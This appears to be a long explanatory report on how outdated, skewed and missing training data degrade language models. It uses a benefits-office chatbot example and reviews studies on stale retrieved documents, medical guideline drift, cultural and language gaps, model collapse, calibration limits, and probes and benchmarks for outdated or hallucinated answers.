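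The researchers asked each question without a document and kept those the model answered correctly. They then added one document containing outdated advice and asked again. On medical questions, a small Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and a small Qwen model in 37%, even though the document stated its year and the prompt didn't tell the models to trust it. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

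With that instruction, four open models lost between 17% and 91% of their correct answers, depending on the model and which of the four subjects was tested. Both extremes came from Llama-3.1-70B, a large model, which lost 17% with old software documents and 91% with old medical ones. In a separate test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one old document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

A benefits office could easily write such an instruction for a good reason: it would want the chatbot to rely on official leaflets rather than on what the model learned from the web. Retrieval works because the model relies on the documents it is given. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current medical advice instead, the models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had previously got wrong. If the office told its chatbot to distrust leaflets, it would also lose corrections like these.

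The researchers found that putting a date on every document did little to prevent outdated answers. For 50 of the reversals, they showed models the same old document twice and changed only the stated date of the question, so that the advice was valid the first time and had expired the second time. The two largest models, Qwen-72B and Llama-70B, changed their answers correctly in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen-72B got all 50 right, and Llama-70B got 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved much less.

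It is partly reasonable for a model to fail when it has only the leaflets' dates. A leaflet from 2018 may still be correct, and a reader can't tell from its date whether anybody has replaced it. The office therefore needs to record when each leaflet stopped applying, which it can do only after the rate changes.

The researchers also tried a program that sorted retrieved documents by relevance, date and signs that they had been replaced. With one current and two outdated documents, it reduced the share of lost answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It made little difference without dates, and wrong dates could rank the outdated documents first. All the documents in the main tests were one-line recommendations, so the figures might differ for longer leaflets that include background and exceptions.

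### Medical guidelines

Medicine is a good field for testing whether models give outdated answers because professional societies publish dated advice and revise it. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about advice that had changed, using language models to extract and check the differences between guidelines. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two other plausible options and "I don't know".

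GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and advice that a medical society had since replaced 15.1% of the time. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B chose the current advice 54.9% of the time and the replaced advice 25.3%. The questions were all about revised advice, so these rates don't apply to ordinary medical questions, most of which concern advice that hasn't changed. Some of the revisions would also make little difference to a patient. But the models did worst on recently revised advice, which a doctor might ask about.

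Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which fits the example of the mayor. Accuracy dropped much more sharply on the news questions, probably because nobody can predict the date of an actor's death, while trials and debates often point towards new medical advice before a medical society adopts it.

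The medical questions also weaken the case for putting dates in prompts. They included the year of the current guideline, and the models still often chose the old advice. When the researchers instead gave the year of the earlier guideline and asked what it had recommended, accuracy was only 25% to 54% of the accuracy for current advice. Anyone reviewing a treatment from 2015 needs the older advice, so a model that had learned only the latest guideline would be of little use to them.

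In a further test, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with the old advice and with the new for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at about the right year in under 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern.

Search tools gave mixed results in this comparison. One raised GPT-5's accuracy on current advice from 79.7% to 85.3%, while another lowered it to 76.6%. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by little more than a point either way. In one failure, the tool had found the right guideline, but a web search added conflicting pages and the model answered wrongly. This fits the near-perfect corrections Ahmed and colleagues observed when they gave each model a single current document. Models seem to use the right document well when it is the only one they get, so the difficulty is in finding it and leaving out the others.

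### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | If the fact changed after the cutoff | If older text outnumbers the newer fact | If the chatbot retrieves an old document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Works until the next change | Works if the developer gives recent text enough weight | No effect on the document |
| Retrieval | Works if the document is current | Works if the document is current | Works only if someone removes the old document or marks it as expired |
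| A date in the question | Cannot supply the missing fact | Sometimes works | Rarely enough |
| Editing the model | Possible in principle, one fact at a time | Partly works in experiments | No effect on the document |

Retraining is the most thorough remedy but also the slowest. Pęzik and colleagues note that developers rarely make major updates, because training a large model further is often impractical and can damage what it learned before (catastrophic forgetting). A new collection of web pages doesn't guarantee newer answers, as RedPajama showed. Developers would also have to remove old versions of pages or repeat the recent ones, as the Pile's makers did with Wikipedia. But they might not want to remove all the old text, because people also ask what the rules used to be.

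Retrieval is much more practical for a figure that changes every year, because the office can replace a rate table in minutes and see which document the chatbot used. Retrieval is less suited to old assumptions that nobody thinks to look up. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model with a search tool may fail to detect that a question depends on recent information, so it may never search. For example, someone who asks the chatbot to help plan a household budget may not mention the carer's rate, although the budget depends on it.

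Editing a model means changing a stored fact without retraining it. The ROME and MEMIT methods do this by altering selected weights. Hossain and colleagues tested a different kind of edit, which shifts the model's internal activity while it answers. This edit produced the new name in 32% to 54% of the conflicts they had already identified and held back for testing, but it also changed 15% to 21% of the answers in a comparison group without conflicts. Adding a short date to the prompt recovered the new name in more of the conflicts on every model. The researchers could not reliably detect conflicts in advance, so in practice they would not have known when to apply the edit.

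They also warn that the same technique could insert a false fact and leave no trace of where it came from. That is a serious drawback for an overseer, who can read a new rate table but not an edit to a model's activity. Whoever edits the carer's rate must already know the new figure, so it is simpler to put it in a document.

### Checks that follow the calendar

Checking the data before training is still worthwhile for text that is already old. An auditor can count how many versions of the same page a dataset contains, see whether new crawls consist mostly of old pages, and check whether removing duplicates deleted recent copies the developer meant to keep. Developers could also publish a cutoff for each main source rather than one for the whole model. Even then, the office would need to test the finished model, because GPT-OSS-120B's scores dropped ten months before its published cutoff.

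Whoever runs the chatbot has to be responsible for facts that change later. The office knows when new rates take effect, so on that day it could replace the table, withdraw the old leaflet or mark it as expired, and ask the chatbot for the rate in several ways, with and without a date. It would also need to update its test answers. It should include a few questions about last year's rate, because some claimants will be disputing old payments.

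A small office may not hear about every rule change, especially if its chatbot covers rules made elsewhere. The body that changes a rule could help by publishing when the new document takes effect, when it expires and what it replaces, much like the details Ahmed and colleagues recommend that retrieval systems record. If the ministry did this with each new rate, every office could update its documents on the same day, whichever model it used.

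## What happens to people and subjects the data leaves out

When parliament raises the carer's rate, the ministry can tell every benefits office the same day, but nobody announces who is missing from the training data. The benefits office has few files on rural claimants and none on the rare lung-disease payment. Ordinary training does little about either gap, because it rewards a model for being right on average.

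### How an average hides a small group

Suppose that 95% of the chatbot's cases come from one large group of claimants, and it gets 4% of them wrong. The other 5% come from a small group, and it gets 20% of those wrong. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.8% + 1.0% = 4.8%

A manager who sees only the 4.8% would not guess that people in the small group are five times as likely to get a wrong answer. The average also affects which improvements look worthwhile:

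| Version of the chatbot | Error, large group | Error, small group | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Small group's error halved | 4% | 10% | 4.3% |
| Large group's error cut by a quarter | 3% | 20% | 3.85% |
| Large group better, small group worse | 3% | 25% | 4.1% |

By the overall figure, the last version beats the second, although it gives the small group the worst service in the table.

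Training also tends to neglect small groups. It reduces the average penalty over all examples, so a group that supplies 5% of them has little influence on the result. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that the expected adjustment for a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, and that later adjustments for more common material can overwrite it. Larger models retain more rare facts, so the neglect isn't inevitable. It is worst when the small group needs a different answer from everyone else, as farm workers do when the chatbot treats their seasonal earnings as a monthly salary.

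Even a fact the model has learned may not reach the user. Many programs keep text coherent by discarding the least likely words before choosing one. Suppose the chatbot gives two common benefits probabilities of 70% and 24%, and gives the right answer, the lung-disease payment, 6%. A program that keeps the most likely options until their probabilities total at least 90% will stop after the first two, so the right answer cannot appear.

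### Wrong proportions and missing cases

A developer can partly correct wrong proportions by reweighting, which means making some examples count more than others. If each case from the small group counts 19 times, the two groups have equal influence, because 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. With the original error rates, the weighted average error is 12%, and reducing the small group's errors lowers that average much more than it would without reweighting. But 19 copies of a case contain no more information than one. If a caseworker recorded a farm worker's wage wrongly, that mistake also counts 19 times.

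Reweighting cannot help a group with no cases in the data, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. The chatbot will usually still answer questions about the group, using what it has learned about other people.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* when they asked nine open models to answer the World Values Survey as people from 59 countries would. In the real survey, about 60% of Americans said they trusted their family completely, compared with more than 95% of Iraqis. In GLM-4-9B's simulated answers, both figures were around 40%. On more than half of the questions, its answers for Iraq were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis. Its training data presumably included something about Iraq, so this is a case of scarce data rather than none. Most of the nine models were also more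 accurate for richer countries.

Gaps in the data can make models less accurate about subjects as well as people. In one test that Badhe and colleagues cite, open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even though the prompt included the relevant signs.

### Where the 79% and the 12% come from

In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that 16 AI models available by June 2024 correctly answered, on average, 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Bengio and colleagues cite these figures in the *International AI Safety Report* to illustrate the cultural gap.

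The researchers wrote 500 questions on topics such as the snacks preschool children eat, and usually had five local people answer each one. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs. The models answered questions about the United States in English and questions about Ethiopia in Amharic, so the 67-point gap reflects both poor knowledge of Ethiopia and poor command of Amharic.

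GPT-4 scored 31.6 points higher on questions about South Korea than on questions about North Korea, although both sets were in Korean. Language can't explain much of that gap, but the shortage of published material about daily life in North Korea could. The researchers also struggled to find North Koreans to answer the questions, so the reference answers may be less reliable.

Bengio and colleagues also mention *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which tested models of GPT-4's generation in 83 languages and found much lower performance in those with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. Both sets of results were already old when the Safety Report came out in February 2026.

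*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) repeated the everyday-life questions with a newer model, GPT-4.1. It scored 80.2% on the United States, 35.4% on Ethiopia in Amharic and 42.2% on Ethiopia in English. Switching to English closed only about 7 points of the 45-point gap with the United States. The rest of the gap comes mostly from missing knowledge, though strict scoring may also contribute. The scoring program looks for an exact match after simplifying word endings, which is harder in some languages than in others. When people marked one system's Persian answers by hand, its score rose by 18 points.

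### Whether newer models have closed the gap

In 2024, GPT-4's widest gap between two countries on these questions was 57.3 points. GPT-4.1 scored 47.8 points lower on Northern Nigeria, in Hausa, than on the United States. The smaller gap suggests some progress, but the questions have been public since 2024, and developers may have trained on them. One team combined GPT-5.2 with retrieved documents and scored 97.8% on Ethiopia and 100% on China. On newly collected questions for other places, the team averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 without documents. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some models had learned the old questions.

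Scores on the new questions also depend heavily on the format. When GPT-4.1 had to write short answers in English, it scored 72.0% on Australia and 43.4% on Morocco. When it could choose from four options, it scored 90.3% and 84.9%, so the gap shrank from 29 points to 5. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found a larger difference between formats when it tested models on the culture of Igbo speakers, a population of tens of millions, mostly in Nigeria. GPT-OSS 120B chose the right option 89.9% of the time, but people judged only 3.4% of its written answers (two of 59) fully correct, which is a demanding standard. Still, written answers are closer to ordinary use, since people who ask a chatbot about a custom don't normally give it options to choose from.

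The strongest recent models do much better, at least on some cultures. In *PUMA* (2026), a test of Polish culture using images and documents, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 61.7 and the newer Claude Fable 5 averaged 78.0. On pictures of contemporary life, the score rose from 36 to 62. These results are evidence of progress, but the test has no equivalent questions about an English-speaking country, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

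*CulturalRiddles* (2026) tests models on riddles from many communities. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 79.4% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 76.3%, but most models scored below 40%, and even the strongest had trouble with riddles from some communities. Two versions of the Swiss model Apertus scored 15.2% and 19.6%, although about 40% of its pretraining text was not English, so a large share of text in other languages evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of knowledge. Web search lowered GPT-5.5's score by 11.8 points. When a Swahili riddle asked for the home of the "Lunatic Express", several models named the railway instead, perhaps because searching strengthens the most familiar association.

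So the gap has probably narrowed for people who can use the best models, but much less for those who rely on small or older ones. The language people use also affects the answers they get. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were generally more proficient in English, but almost all could draw on more local knowledge in the local language. These two effects can cancel out, so a model may have more local knowledge than its score in either language suggests. The benefits office should therefore test its chatbot in every language its claimants use. The study excluded models that scored 35% or less on any part of the test, so the finding may not hold for the weakest models.

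### Many speakers, little text

A language can have many speakers but very little text online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and Icelandic about 320,000, but Icelandic has a disproportionately large presence on the web. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compared 7,613 languages on their strength in daily life and their presence online, using web data from November 2023. It classed 27% as "Invisible Giants", strong offline but nearly absent online.

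The label "giant" is an exaggeration. Khanna and Li split the languages at the median on each scale, so a "giant" only has to be stronger offline than half of the world's languages, most of which are small. The paper's summary says the roughly 2,000 languages in this category all have millions of speakers, which can't be true. Although the mismatch between speakers and text is real, the 27% figure depends on the cutoff the researchers chose.

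*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models listed for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, at the end of each year from 2020 to 2025. English gained up to 50,000 models a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four. Among languages that had any models, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, got a Microsoft translation system in 2013, before Somali or Igbo had one.

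The newest models can score better even as this gap widens, because Occhini and colleagues counted models without measuring their quality. One good multilingual model can help speakers of a language more than dozens of poor ones, and another thousand English models would add little for English speakers.

Bengali shows how several disadvantages combine. Its speakers make up nearly 4% of the world's population, but less than 0.5% of web content is in Bengali, according to *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026). The paper estimates that developers have 67 English tokens for every Bengali one, though this is only a rough guide because it compares two collections made for different purposes. Each Bengali token also represents less text, because programs that split text into tokens mostly suit the Latin alphabet and cut Bengali words into small fragments. In Roy and Roy's example, the English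 error message "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens and its Bengali equivalent takes 13. A Bengali model would therefore need more tokens than an English one to learn from the same amount of writing.

### Rulers and pen marks in skin cancer images

Medical data can leave out a combination of features rather than a group of patients. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* described two examples in August 2026, both involving models that look for cancer in pictures of skin.

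Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious spot before photographing it. One model learned to associate these marks with cancer, and it produced 40% more false positives when the marks were present. Patients with harmless spots could therefore face needless worry and perhaps surgery.

The other example involves pictures from two clinics. One specialised in cancer and often placed a ruler beside a tumour to track its growth, while the other was a general skin clinic with a different camera. A model trained on both sets can learn to associate a ruler and a certain image quality with cancer. It will score well on held-back pictures from the same clinics, because the ruler helps predict cancer there. But someone who photographs a dangerous mole at home probably won't include a ruler, and the model may count its absence as evidence against cancer.

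Balancing the pictures by sex or skin tone would not fix this, because the collection has too few pictures of cancer without a ruler. If it has a few, the developer can give them more weight. If it has none, someone has to collect them or remove the rulers from the existing images.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed a tool called G-AUDIT to find such clues before training. It checks whether a detail would help predict the diagnosis and whether a model could detect that detail. In a set of medical images, the riskiest details were the height and width of the image and the year of collection. In a set of health records, the doctor's specialty carried more risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. An auditor who only counted patients by sex and race would have missed these risks. The tool ranks possible shortcuts, but it doesn't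 measure how many more mistakes a model makes for women, older people or people with dark skin. To find that out, a hospital has to test the finished model on each group.

### When more data helps

Adding data can help, but the results depend on which data people add. Jian and colleagues compared a version of Llama 2 with versions that other developers had trained further on text in six languages. Average accuracy at predicting survey answers rose slightly for all six. For Arabic, the average gain was about 1.6%, with results ranging from a loss of 1.2% in Jordan to a gain of 3.4% in Morocco. These are relative changes, so a rise of 1.6% would take a score of 0.600 to about 0.610.

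One likely reason is that Arabic text comes from many countries with different customs, so a general collection may contain little about what Jordanians think. Llama 2 is a small model from 2023, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains in newer models.

More specific information worked better. Before each question, the researchers gave the models the same group's real answers to three related questions. Accuracy rose for nearly all the models, and the differences between countries usually shrank. For GLM-4-9B, the spread in accuracy across countries, relative to the average, fell by almost half, from 0.0486 to 0.0255. Such information is hard to supply, because someone must already have surveyed the group. The search method also mattered. When a small Qwen model first rewrote the search in its own words, it sometimes retrieved material that reinforced its original mistake.

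Sometimes a model doesn't need new data because it has already learned the relevant information, even though its answers in English don't reflect it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100% when asked in English whether Jordanians would choose freedom or security. When asked in Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79.2%, much closer to the 90% of Jordanians who chose security in a survey.

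Adding training data worked more clearly for skin images. In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues tested existing skin-disease models on 656 images that included many patients with dark skin. The models did worse on dark skin than on light skin, but further training on these images closed the gap. The images supplied the examples of dark skin that had been missing, and biopsies had confirmed the diagnoses. Adding only more images of light skin would have made dark skin an even smaller share of the data.

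Models built for a region give mixed results. Myung and colleagues found that HyperCLOVA-X, from the South Korean company Naver, beat GPT-4 on questions about North Korea, probably because its training data contained more Korean material. But in *CulturalRiddles*, models adapted to a region improved no more on that region than on others. Retrieval also had mixed effects for one team in the task organised by Ousidhoum and colleagues, improving answers about Ethiopia and Japan but sometimes worsening those about Britain and the United States.

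### How poor service can lead to less data

Gaps in data can also grow without anyone intending it. Suppose the benefits office retrains its chatbot every year on the latest enquiries, and 10% of them come from the countryside. If a third of rural users stop using the chatbot each year because its answers are wrong, and nobody in the city does, the rural share falls to 6.9% after one year and 4.7% after two. Rural claimants would then appear to need less help, when they have started telephoning or stopped asking.

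Roy and Roy describe a similar cycle for languages. Languages with more text online get better models, which attract more users and investment and so lead to more development. Poor internet access strengthens the cycle. In rural Bangladesh, 36.5% of people use the internet, compared with 71.4% in cities, so many Bengali speakers can neither use an online assistant nor add to the text it learns from.

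There is less evidence that bad answers themselves drive people away. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the figure is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Cost and internet access could explain much of that difference. The survey of Kenya and Nigeria by Oyemike and colleagues can't show whether bad answers made people stop, because everyone in it was still using AI. Measuring the effect would require following new users to see whether those who received worse answers were more likely to stop. The benefits office can protect itself more simply by adding phone calls and letters to its training files.

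### Training on text that models wrote

The second cycle begins when AI-written text goes back into training data. Suppose one enquiry in 1,000 concerns the lung-disease payment, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 artificial enquiries. The chance that none of them mentions the payment is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

If the office trains its next chatbot only on those enquiries, there is a 37% chance that the payment will disappear permanently from the training data. Rare cases tend to be lost first, because a common benefit has practically no chance of disappearing.

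A low temperature speeds this up. If 10% of the original enquiries are rural and the model picks between rural and urban ones at a temperature of 0.5, only 1.2% of its artificial enquiries will be rural. If a second model is trained on those and uses the same temperature, about 0.015% of its enquiries will be rural.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a language model on text written by the previous version. The models lost rare material first, and later versions wrote repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human text in each round.

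Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that collapse depends on discarding the old data. If developers keep the original text and add each new batch of artificial text to it, errors stay limited instead of growing with every round. But in 2025 Dohmatob and colleagues showed mathematically, for a simplified kind of model, that even one artificial example in 1,000 can stop a larger dataset from bringing further improvement. Developers who keep their human text therefore seem able to avoid total collapse, but that text still has to contain the rare cases.

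This is a particular problem for languages with little human text to keep. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, suggest using commercial models to write new text in Hausa, which has about 80 million speakers, and Fongbe, which has about 2 million, mostly in Benin. A language detector recognised all of GPT-4o Mini's answers as Hausa when they asked for Hausa, but only 53% as Fongbe when they asked for Fongbe. Across the two models they tested, the detector most often labelled the failed Fongbe attempts as English, Yoruba or French.

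The researchers obtained more than 23,000 usable Hausa words and 8,500 Fongbe words for less than ten cents. They did not train a model on this text, so we don't know whether it would help or harm one. A language detector can remove English sentences from a Fongbe collection, but Fongbe speakers would have to check whether the remaining sentences describe life in Benin correctly and add the words and customs the model never learned.

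## Whether a model can detect flaws in its own training data

Fongbe speakers can recognise a false description of life in Benin because they know the country from experience as well as from text, whereas a language model in training has only the text. According to one argument, the model therefore cannot detect some flaws in the data, however capable it is, because two different worlds can produce the same dataset.

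### Two towns with the same posts

In Alderton, half the people rent their homes, and renters post online four times as often as owners. In Birchwood, 80% of people rent, and everybody posts equally often. In both towns, renters write 80% of the posts. If the posts are otherwise alike, training on either town's posts produces the same model. The model will give the same answer for both towns when asked what share of people rent, so it must be wrong about at least one.

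The general rule is that a group's share of the data is proportional to its true share multiplied by its chance of being recorded:

observed share of group g = (true share of g × recording rate of g) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

With two groups, it is easier to use odds. The odds of renter to owner in the posts equal the odds in the town multiplied by how much more often renters post. In Alderton that is 1 × 4, and in Birchwood it is 4 × 1. Many other towns would give the same result:

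| Residents who rent | Renters' posting rate compared with owners' | Posts written by renters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 80% |
| 67% | 2 times | 80% |
| 80% | the same | 80% |
| 89% | half | 80% |

Collecting more posts would make the 80% more precise, but it would not show which row of the table is true.

The argument assumes that the posts contain no other clues, but real collections often contain some. If the posts include account names, an analyst could see that each renter in Alderton writes four times as much as each owner. But that clue disappears if renters are instead four times as likely to have an account. If someone has also posted the town's census figure, a model could in principle connect the two numbers, but only because the census counted people in a different way.

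The same reasoning applies to the benefits office. Suppose the word "evasive" appears in 12% of the notes about claimants with foreign names and 3% of the notes about everybody else. The notes would be the same whether those claimants were evasive four times as often or caseworkers were four times as ready to write the word. If the files contain nothing about the lung-disease payment, either nobody asked about it or nobody recorded the enquiries. The training data is also the same whether parliament raises the carer's rate a month after the cutoff or leaves it unchanged for years.

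### Why calibration doesn't help

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the statements it rates as 80% likely should be true. Developers usually check this on examples they held back from training, which come from the same source as the training data.

Suppose a model gives every post an 80% probability of having been written by a renter. On held-back posts, it is perfectly calibrated in both towns. Its average penalty, under the logarithmic formula used in training, is 0.50 in both, and no other single probability would do better. If someone applies the same 80% to randomly chosen residents instead, the penalty is still 0.50 in Birchwood but rises to 0.92 in Alderton, where a model that assigned 50% would have a penalty of 0.69. The developer can't detect this difference without a sample of residents.

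Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) analyse a broader version of this problem mathematically in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They divide the differences between training data and the people a model will serve into those the model can pick up from the text and those it can't. The second kind often includes who wrote or labelled a text, as well as information that a human reader would see but the model loses when it turns the text into numbers.

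The usual correction, reweighting, gives each training example a weight equal to its frequency in the target population divided by its frequency in the training data. The right weights for Alderton are 0.625 for a renter's post and 2.5 for an owner's, while for Birchwood both are 1. Nobody can tell which pair of weights to use by reading the posts.

Lin and colleagues therefore calculate how bad the error could be if hidden differences had a given strength:

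worst-case loss = adjusted loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Here the adjusted loss is the model's error after correction for the visible differences. A researcher can estimate σ and ν from the data. The first measures how poorly the text predicts the model's errors, and the second measures how unevenly the correction weights the training examples. The other three numbers describe the hidden variables: how much they would help predict the errors (C_Y), how much they add to the differences between the populations (C_D), and how closely those two effects are related (ρ). The researcher has to assume values for these, using measured variables as a guide. In experiments, training a model to reduce this worst case improved its results on the target population more than the standard correction did. The method protects against a hidden flaw without detecting it, and even this requires some text from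 the target population.

### Reading outdated facts from a model's activity

Outdated facts are a good test of the argument because public records show what changed and when. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, took 1,342 facts from Wikidata about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. They turned these into 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026, and put them to six open assistants with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They sorted many of the answers into five categories, depending on whether the fact had changed since the model's cutoff and whom the model named:

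| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | Answer | Example from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Correct | Head of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Already outdated at the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | Already outdated at the cutoff | Coach of PSG in 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Correct at the cutoff, outdated since | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
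| Confabulation | Yes | Matches nobody in the record | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

In all six models, confabulations outnumbered the two kinds of outdated answer combined. Llama 2 gave 864 confabulations and 355 outdated answers. Some apparent confabulations may instead be due to matching errors or gaps in Wikidata.

The researchers first tried existing methods of detecting unreliable answers. Some measure entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible words. Another compares several answers to the same question to check whether they agree in meaning. Others use a classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than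 chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

These methods averaged between 0.49 and 0.56 across the six models. Confidence is a poor guide here because a model can name a former coach every time with no sign of uncertainty. Nearly a third of the stale recalls had lower entropy than the typical correct answer.

Elbadry and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. It multiplies each number in that activity (h) by a weight (w), adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the fact has changed:

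p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The researchers set w and the constant b using 80% of the facts and tested the probe on the rest. Questions about later years are more likely to concern changed facts, so a probe could score well by detecting the year alone. To reduce this risk, they used only questions about years after each model's cutoff. The probe's scores still ranged from 0.80 for the larger Gemma model to 0.93 for Mistral.

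In a simulation, the researchers could check only 20% of each model's answers against Wikidata. They found 63% of the stale facts when they used the probe to choose which answers to check, and 45% when they used entropy. A random choice would find about 20%, so entropy helped somewhat, even though it barely distinguished changed facts from unchanged ones. Every check in the simulation returned the correct answer, which a real search often won't.

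### What the probe learned from Wikidata

These results don't refute the argument about the two towns, even though a finished model's activity evidently contains information about which of its facts are out of date. A prime minister in office at the cutoff might resign a month later or serve for five more years. The training data is the same in either case, so the model is the same, and the same question produces the same activity and the same probe score. The score therefore can't depend on whether the prime minister resigned. It must depend on information from before the cutoff, perhaps that the post changes hands often or that an election was due.

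The researchers tested how far the simplest of these clues would go. They used only the number of changes per year before the cutoff (r) and the years since the cutoff (t):

chance of a change = 1 − e^(−r × t)

If a football club changed its coach four times in eight years, r is 0.5, and the chance of a change within two years is 63%. For a company that changed its chair once in eight years, the chance is 22%. This formula needs neither access to the model nor a measure of its confidence. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, it scored 0.71, well above the confidence methods. The probe scored 0.91 on the same questions, so the model's activity contains information beyond the rate of change. In the checking simulation, the formula found 49% of the stale facts.

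The probe also had to learn how much weight to give the clues, and it learned this from Wikidata entries dated after the models' cutoffs. One type of classifier that reads the model's internal activity scored 0.55 in its usual form, which predicts whether a statement is true. It scored 0.82 when the researchers used the dated entries to train it on which facts had changed.

The experiment therefore narrows the claim that a model can't detect outdated knowledge. A model's activity can help predict which facts have probably changed, once somebody supplies examples of facts that did, but it can't reveal that a particular change has happened. Some of the training text may be newer than the single cutoff date the researchers assigned to each model, so the probe might sometimes have picked up traces of the new holder's name.

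People also have to add the probe to a model, and without one, the models in the study kept giving outdated answers. The benefits office could use a probe only with a model whose internal activity it can read, which rules out most commercial assistants. The method worked worst for facts that rarely appear with a date in training text. It scored 0.78 for the quarter of facts with the fewest dated mentions in one large web collection, compared with 0.95 for the quarter with the most. A rare benefit is likely to be in the quarter with the fewest.

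### When the newer fact is already in the model

Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on models' internal activity and got a much worse result, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66 depending on the model. At one setting, the detector flagged up to 11% of questions but caught only 3% to 23% of the cases it was meant to find. When they used it to decide which answers to edit, the edit corrected at most 8% of those cases.

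The two detectors had different tasks. Elbadry and colleagues tried to detect whether a fact had changed after the cutoff, when the model could have learned little or nothing about the new holder. Hossain and colleagues tried to find cases in which the model can produce both names but is more likely to give the old one. In the example of the town whose mayor changed, Elbadry and colleagues would be looking for a mayor elected after training ended, and Hossain and colleagues for a mayor named less often in the training data than the previous one. Clues such as how often the post changes hands might help detect an election after the cutoff, but they are much less useful for predicting which of two names a model will give.

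Conflicts between two learned names were also rare. The smallest model had only about 210, which is not many for training and testing a detector. But the small number can't be the whole explanation, because Elbadry and colleagues got a score of 0.83 for a Qwen model with only a few hundred questions about changed facts. Unlike Elbadry and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues tested models that had not been trained as assistants. The detector Hossain and colleagues built did not reliably find conflicts, but its failure doesn't prove that the models' activity contains no sign of them.

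### Guessing and declining to answer

A model might at least recognise a gap in its training data by declining to answer when it lacks the information. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

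hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't give the right answer. Artificial Analysis' page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the lowest rate as 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a much higher rate, 59%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

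GPT-6.2 Astra answered more of the questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which got 79% right. Fable's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That means it guessed wrongly on more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly. So the two models with the most factual knowledge are poor at declining to answer when they don't know the answer.

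However, the rate is easy to misread. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Suppose one model gets 79 questions in 100 right and 12 wrong, and another gets 40 right and 10 wrong. Their hallucination rates are 57% and 17%, but their users would see almost the same number of wrong answers.

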